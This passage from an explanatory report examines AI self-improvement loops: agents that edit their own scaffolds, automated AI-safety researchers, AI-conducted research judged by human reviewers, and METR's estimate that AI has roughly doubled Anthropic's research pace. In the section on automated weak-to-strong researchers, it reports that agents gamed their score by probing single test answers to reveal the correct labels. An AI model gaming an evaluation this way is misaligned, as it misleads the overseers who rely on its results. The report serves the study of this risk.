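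All these averages are close to the original run's 0.778. Perhaps the tasks, or the fixed language model that attempts them, leave little room for improvement. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a related problem, in which self-editing agents stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. A team that includes researchers from Cambridge and Nvidia is working on a method to keep them improving past that point. A changing test can keep pushing an agent to improve, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the agent has really improved.

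### How far frozen weights can go

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ask how far an agent can improve if it can rewrite its scaffold but not its weights. They compare the agent to a craftsman in a workshop that can change, where better tools let him do more without making his hands more skilful.

Their argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that a new scaffold can put more changes within the agent's reach while the weights W stay fixed. For example, an agent might write a script that runs one failing test in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check repairs that it couldn't check before. The other is that W sets a maximum quality V*(W), so that

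V(z) ≤ V*(W)

for every output z that the model can produce with any scaffold it can build. Together these imply that gains can hold up for a while as the scaffold grows, but must eventually shrink to zero. Raising the ceiling then takes new weights or a new architecture.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say they haven't proved either assumption, and they can't say how high the ceiling is. If it is far above what today's agents achieve, it places no practical limit on them. An agent that can write any software can also write code to train another model, and once it does, the system's weights are no longer frozen.

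In this theory, adding agents and choosing the best of their answers can't beat the best answer that any one of them could reach, though it may get there sooner. A majority vote can do better, but only if the agents make different mistakes. In a test with 30 agents from one model family, most of the agents failed on 23 of 55 tasks.

Two Claude models worked on the same 55 tasks, all real software bugs from SWE-bench Lite. They had up to four rounds to fix each bug, with five runs per task under each of three kinds of feedback. The table shows how much each round after the first raised the best share of tests passed so far, averaged over all tasks.

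| Model | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.7 points | 3.6 points | 3.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet | 15.6 points | 6.8 points | 2.9 points |

The gains shrank, as the theory predicts, but there are simpler explanations. Once a model had fixed a bug, it could gain nothing more on that task, and the bugs that remained were harder. The loop also stopped after a success, so the effect of further revisions is unknown. Sonnet fixed 85–89% of the bugs by the researchers' measure, while Haiku fixed 44–49%. The kind of feedback made no detectable difference, but the experiment was too small to rule one out.

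Programmers showed a similar slowdown before AI tools, which makes the cause even less clear. Each saved revision changed about 77% as much code as the one before in AI-assisted sessions, and 86% in sessions that predate the tools. People also make large changes first and polish later, which doesn't show that their abilities have reached a ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but haven't run, an experiment that could settle the question by keeping the model fixed, adding one scaffold capability at a time, and measuring both the gain per round and pass@k.

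### Research with a score to maximise

All these agents work toward a score that someone else chose. Research also involves forming hypotheses and designing experiments, and agents can now do much of this when a program can grade the outcome.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. Progress has a natural scale here. If the weak model scores w, the strong model scores c when trained on correct answers, and a new method scores m, the share of the gap recovered is

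(m − w)/(c − w)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 of it in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared results on a forum. The researchers had expected some of the agents' methods to fail.

The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because the people only tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting the test. In some cases they changed the answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. None of the researchers had predicted how the agents would cheat.

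The discoveries transferred unevenly. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their adaptation of the method was at fault, rather than the method itself. Even so, for a model to improve its successor this way, its discoveries need to work on larger models too.

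People also supplied starting directions, in addition to the problem and the score. When the agents chose their own directions, they converged on a few approaches, much as proposers in language-model self-play settle on a few kinds of question. Giving each agent a different starting direction led to faster progress and a better final result.

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, while preserving general ability. The best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures. Public benchmarks measured all ten behaviours, so the result extends the evidence to more problems but not to research that has no score to measure success.

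### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data that no longer resemble its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs and full web access.

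The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken GPU environments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on this work. But the research was poor. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, often close to the authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

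The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than producing it (a generation–verification gap), which training could exploit if AI reviewers can recognise good research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

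Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold produced nearly all the same failures, so the original scaffold probably didn't cause them. Stronger models have appeared since.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an October 2026 experiment that gave agents even more freedom by letting them choose their own questions. They produced five papers. Two AI reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, rated the papers' correctness at 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5, but their novelty at only 3.0 and 2.2. Gemini judged all five good enough for a workshop, and Muse judged none good enough for a main conference. These are AI judgments, but they fit the shadow evaluations, where agents were much better at carrying out research than at finding questions worth researching.

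### Judging what is worth trying

Research judgment can also be tested without experiments, by asking models which of two ideas is better. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety proposals on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5, the best model, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Most models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest at general agent tasks.

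With only 92 pairs, guessing would often score between 45% and 55%, so even Fable 5's result is only about two standard errors above chance. The test also measures quick opinions. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered view. The results do show that large gains in coding have not brought an obvious gain in this kind of judgment.

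Anthropic found more progress on a smaller decision, choosing the next step in a research session. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked Claude models to suggest a better step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But almost any sensible alternative to a detour had a good chance of winning. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the comparisons.

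*IdeaTaste* (November 2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of research communities in four areas. The proposals fell well short of matching that work. The models often found the topics that researchers were working on but were worse at identifying the specific approaches that researchers went on to pursue. Because the benchmark scores proposals on their resemblance to human research, a model with original and better ideas would also score badly.

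It isn't clear how much this weakness limits the loop. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already very good at such work. Wen and colleagues suggest that trying many different ideas might largely replace good taste, at least where experiments take little compute and a score identifies the best ideas. That is plausible for a small model that trains in two hours, but less so for a large training run, where trying hundreds of ideas would take too much compute. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues add that better verifiers would solve only part of the problem, because someone must first decide what is worth evaluating.

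### The four questions

At each turn, the loop gives the language model agent a program, its score and usually a record of earlier attempts. The improvement stays in the code the agent edits, so it helps with the next turn only if that code runs the agent or trains its successor.

In all the scaffold loops, the language model's weights, the tasks, the score and the computing power come from outside the loop. In AIDE²'s main run, the agent that made the edits came from outside too. The automated safety researchers also needed people to choose the problem and to assign each researcher a different approach.

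Within a single loop, improvements usually become smaller or rarer. Repeated bug fixing gained less each round, and AIDE² took longer to find later improvements. The rise from 3x to 52x in Anthropic's test is much larger, but it comes from a series of new models that people built with growing resources. No experiment here shows performance improving by a steady percentage each turn while outside inputs stay fixed.

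The skill that improves is closer to the skill that drives the loop than in most earlier cases, because a better programmer can write a better programming agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some evidence that this helps, but the ignition test, which measured it most directly, showed no clear advantage. Getting better at raising a given score also hasn't reliably made models better at choosing research problems, so if a loop improved only the coding, people would still have to decide what to build next.

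## AI-assisted research at a whole laboratory

Language models now do much of the work of building an AI laboratory's next model, though people still decide what to build. Researchers use the current model to write code, run experiments and analyse results. They use what they learn to build the next model, which then helps with later research. One turn of this loop involves hundreds of people, a vast number of chips and at least one large training run. Nobody can run the same laboratory both with and without AI, so evidence of AI's effect comes from economic models, benchmark trends, measures of code output and staff opinions.

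### When progress sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues extend the growth law from one quantity to two. The first is algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method produces the same model with half the compute, A doubles. The second is capability, C, which rises with both A and the amount of training compute. With staff and compute held fixed, progress speeds itself up if

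a + b × c > 1

All three terms are elasticities:

- a is the effect of past progress on new progress. It is the percentage by which the pace of discovery changes when A rises by 1% and researchers keep the same AI models. Better methods can make the next one easier to find, but using up the easy ideas makes it harder.
- b is the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when models become 1% more capable.
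- c is the percentage by which capability rises when A rises by 1%.

The product b × c therefore measures the path through capabilities, in which better algorithms make better models, which then find better algorithms. As in the growth law, percentage growth rises only if the total exceeds 1, meaning that discovery speeds up more than in proportion to A.

Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.5 and c is 1. The total is 0.8, so doubling A makes discovery 1.74 times as fast, and A's percentage growth rate falls by 13%. If AI became more useful in research and b rose to 0.8, the total would be 1.1. Doubling A would then make discovery 2.14 times as fast, and A's percentage growth rate would rise.

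The condition doesn't mention full automation, which is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet it.

### Nine percent against fifteen

Nobody has measured a and b well, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors that are easier to estimate:

return to research × research gain per capability point × capability points per unit of efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI built by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes people, experiments and AI assistance. They assume that efficiency and effort have each tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. The last factor is about 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points. They estimate this factor by comparing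 models' scores with their training compute, assuming that better algorithms help in the same way as more compute.

They say they have almost no evidence for the remaining quantity, the research gain per point, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

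Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies at that time had not found a clear benefit from AI. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, but the loop would need a 100% increase to sustain itself.

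Both numbers are very uncertain. The 9% average is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate their gains and because labour is only part of research effort. But the recent rate could be higher than the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last six of the 16 points, the recent rate would be 26% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the rate is increasing.

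The threshold could also change. It relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole training process, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, so even a 9% gain would exceed it. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

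A second method gives more reason for scepticism. If a laboratory divides its research budget efficiently, the gain per point equals the share of that budget it spends on running AI models, multiplied by a number that measures the extent to which better models can substitute for running more copies. Data from models that are now several generations old put that number between 0.15 and 0.3, so the laboratory would have to spend at least half its research budget on running models to reach 15% per point. Outsiders don't know the real share.

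### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this loop so far. From mid-August to late October, METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time staff inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), but companies give it access and free use of their models.

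The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The estimate depends on which models are included and how the trend is drawn. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the latest internal models. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fitted well.

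| Models and trend | Recent pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| The same, without the latest internal models | About 1.7 |
| A jump at Mythos, then a new slope | 1.63 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

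A faster pace could have several causes. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thinks factors other than AI assistance contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

One such factor could be reasoning training, the reinforcement learning used to make reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025, so Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from reasoning training later. If AI assistance is the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up, OpenAI's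 models should speed up a second time, because OpenAI's researchers use coding agents too.

METR may have evidence that answers this objection, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Outsiders can examine the rise in scores but have to trust METR about its cause. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

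Anthropic's own estimates had also been rising. In April 2026 it described the acceleration as well short of a doubling. In August it published a document stating that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

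### How both findings can be true

A loop below the self-sustaining threshold can still double the pace of progress. At 9% per capability point, the three factors in Cunningham and colleagues' condition multiply to about 0.56. Every unit of progress from outside inputs then leads to another 0.56 units through better research tools, which lead to 0.32 more, then 0.18, and so on. If staff and compute keep growing steadily, the total effect settles at

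1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

times the pace without AI assistance. This is close to METR's estimate, although the uncertainty in both numbers means the match could be a coincidence.

If staff and compute stopped growing while loop strength was below 1, each round of progress would help the next less and less, and percentage growth would fall toward zero. At a loop strength of 1 or more, growth would no longer depend on increases in staff or compute. A doubled pace could therefore come from a loop that compounds or from one that only multiplies the effect of a growing budget.

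METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because compute could keep growing at its old rate without speeding up progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimates that compute is currently growing about threefold a year. To test whether the loop compounds, a laboratory would need to hold its staff and compute steady for several turns of the loop, or vary them enough to separate their effects from AI's.

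Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three steps and comes to a similar conclusion. Better models supply more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that the first step works and weaker evidence about the other two. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but says that progress with compute held fixed "could go either way".

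### From a doubled pace to a tenfold gain in labour

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, calculates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the overall pace. The argument in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has three steps:

1. From capability to algorithms. Capability grows with training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute is growing no faster than before, better algorithms must account for all the extra progress. If they used to supply half of progress, they must now improve three times as fast. If they used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.
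2. From algorithms to labour. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, making research two to three times as fast with labour alone takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. From the start of the speed-up to today. Faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, so AI assistance must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the gain in labour is now about tenfold.

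A tenfold gain means each researcher does ten days of work in one day. Cotra considers this more valuable than hiring ten times as many researchers, because large teams spend much of their effort on coordination.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table assumes that algorithms accounted for half of earlier progress and that labour and experiments matter equally, and it leaves out the third step.

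| Overall pace | Required pace of algorithmic progress | Required gain in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR's estimate for all developers would therefore need less than half the gain in labour that its main estimate would.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, also implies a smaller required gain. It states that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If algorithms supplied 80% of earlier progress, they would have to improve 2.25 times as fast to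 double the overall pace, which takes about five times the labour.

Kaplan's account also affects the 15% threshold. If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind recent models, they have probably underestimated the growth of algorithmic efficiency. The return to research would then be higher and the threshold lower.

### Counting code

Cotra's tenfold gain is an inference from the overall pace. Measures of researchers' actual output provide a partial check.

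Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, but this share doesn't measure productivity well. A programmer who spends as long correcting AI-written code as they once spent typing their own gets no more done, even though AI now writes all of it. The total amount of useful code is a better measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

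Kwa estimates what this means for research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else. A standard production function then gives

gain in research output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The answer barely changes if coding and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. If research needed them in fixed proportions, useful code output could at most double, however fast coding became. An eightfold rise is therefore evidence that researchers can use much of the extra code, unless a lot of it is worthless.

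Some of the extra code may be unnecessary. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (plausible range 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for this, and for AI helping less with important code, lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. People also write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate web page for monitoring one experiment. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone.

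Researchers' labour is also only one input to research. Kwa cites a formula in which the speed of research is proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.55, so multiplying labour by 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. The effect on capabilities would be even smaller, because they also depend on training compute.

Cotra's figure of ten in the autumn is much higher than Kwa's 2.5 in the spring, partly because the models were newer and partly because Kwa leaves out AI help with work other than coding. But the gap is also a reason to take the lower estimates of Anthropic's acceleration seriously.

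### Asking staff, and timing them

Surveys cover all of a researcher's work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a roughly fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in early 2026. Cotra mentions informal reports of about twelvefold gains from staff who use Anthropic's internal models. Taken literally and spread over 16 capability points, a twelvefold gain would put the loop almost exactly at the 15% threshold. But the newest models are more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the figure would fall below the threshold.

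These reports are hard to trust because people judge their own speed badly. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made their tasks take 19% longer. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers now took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. The true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI were less likely to be in the trial.

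Survey errors can also make AI look less useful. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that its model was not close to automating research. METR's (2026) review criticised the survey's small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. The upward trend in reported gains probably reflects a real change, but the figures themselves deserve little weight.

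The strength of the loop would be easier to estimate if laboratories regularly measured how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they publish both, along with how well people oversee that research. Cunningham and colleagues would also like to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing and how much each laboratory spends on staff, experiments and running AI models.

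### Waiting for experiments

A researcher who thinks ten times as fast still needs chips to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while final training runs took 10%. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

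The main question is how far researchers' labour can replace experiments. If better judgment lets researchers run fewer or smaller tests, AI can keep speeding up research with the same chips. But if every idea needs a test of a certain size, faster researchers will only create a longer queue of tests. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive, partly because it isn't clear whether experiments must grow along with the largest models.

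METR's assessment gives some newer evidence. Davidson argues that extra AI labour could not have doubled the pace if compute were already a strict bottleneck. If METR is right about the cause, this rules out the strongest version of the objection, but not a bottleneck that appears later, once AI has made the most of the available experiments.

Some algorithms also help only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

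C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, a laboratory with a fixed T would gain nothing from further discoveries. They cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales, at about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold for small models. This may be because researchers looked for methods suited to ever larger models, in which case they might find other kinds of improvement if compute stopped growing.

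Revenue from more capable models can also pay for more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate economic feedback loop. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. The economic loop could ease the compute bottleneck, but it depends on factories, power stations and investors, so it is slower than a software-only loop. Cunningham and colleagues count at least 20 US data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

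### Harder ideas and research judgment

Cunningham and colleagues report that historical studies of software and AI estimate the effect of past progress on new progress at below 1 without other feedback. This is why Cotra's third step requires that AI assistance keep growing. If AI doubled research effort only once, progress would speed up for a while, then slow again as ideas became harder to find.

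According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic's progress from speeding up further. This is important evidence against an early slowdown, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. The finding also covers only the near future, and AI may still be working through a backlog of ideas that people had no time to try.

Research judgment is another possible limit. The shadow evaluations and tests of research taste showed that AI has done much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. METR published further tests in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue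 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's assessment of Anthropic fits this pattern. AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might. Even a small human share limits the total gain. If AI makes 90% of a project ten times as fast and people do the other 10% at the same speed as before, the whole project is 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the project would be only ten times as fast.

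### The time a turn takes

Training and testing a large model takes time, even when research is fast. Suppose one turn of the loop takes six months, with three for research and three for training and testing. If research becomes ten times as fast, the turn takes 3.3 months. Even instant research would leave three months of training and testing, so the laboratory could complete at most twice as many turns a year.

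The length of a turn also limits how capability can accelerate. Capability can grow to infinity in finite time only if turns keep getting shorter. If every turn takes at least three months and adds a finite gain, capability stays finite after any number of years, though it could still grow extremely fast. Laboratories can avoid some of the delay by improving scaffolds or by continuing to train an existing model instead of starting a new one.

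Together, these limits can also create the friction that Lambert expects to keep progress close to linear. METR's result is some evidence against a strong version of this view, since Anthropic's pace rose despite friction. But the comparison depends on the units, because capability points rise with the logarithm of compute. A straight line on the index therefore already represents exponential growth in the compute that an older method would have needed.

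### Forecasts after METR's report

The assessment surprised many forecasters. In an August 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

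On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts. All of its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence was the estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but presents this as a naive extrapolation.

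Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures Project that AI progress will keep accelerating. Even if it doesn't, Davidson expects progress to be two to three times as fast once AI research is fully automated.

The shorter forecasts all rely on the same assessment of one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If reasoning training caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, the forecasts would all be wrong for the same reason. A second laboratory with a similar assessment, or a year in which progress sped up while compute grew more slowly, would be much stronger evidence.

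### The four questions

In this loop, a laboratory uses its better models in further research, where they write code, run experiments and help find new algorithms. The improvements stay in the models' weights, the training methods and the software that researchers use.

Chips, electricity, money, data and research staff still come from outside, and most of them are growing quickly. People also choose the research directions and make the most important decisions about training.

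Anthropic's overall pace of research has probably risen, perhaps doubled, and AI probably accounts for much of the increase. But nobody has measured the gain per turn of the loop with outside inputs held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the loop is too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger, though under other reasonable assumptions it could already be self-sustaining.

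Models that are better at coding and running experiments can help build their successors, so the abilities that improve also drive much of the loop. The loop also needs research judgment, which has improved less clearly. If judgment continues to lag, it will increasingly be what limits each round, and people will have to supply it.
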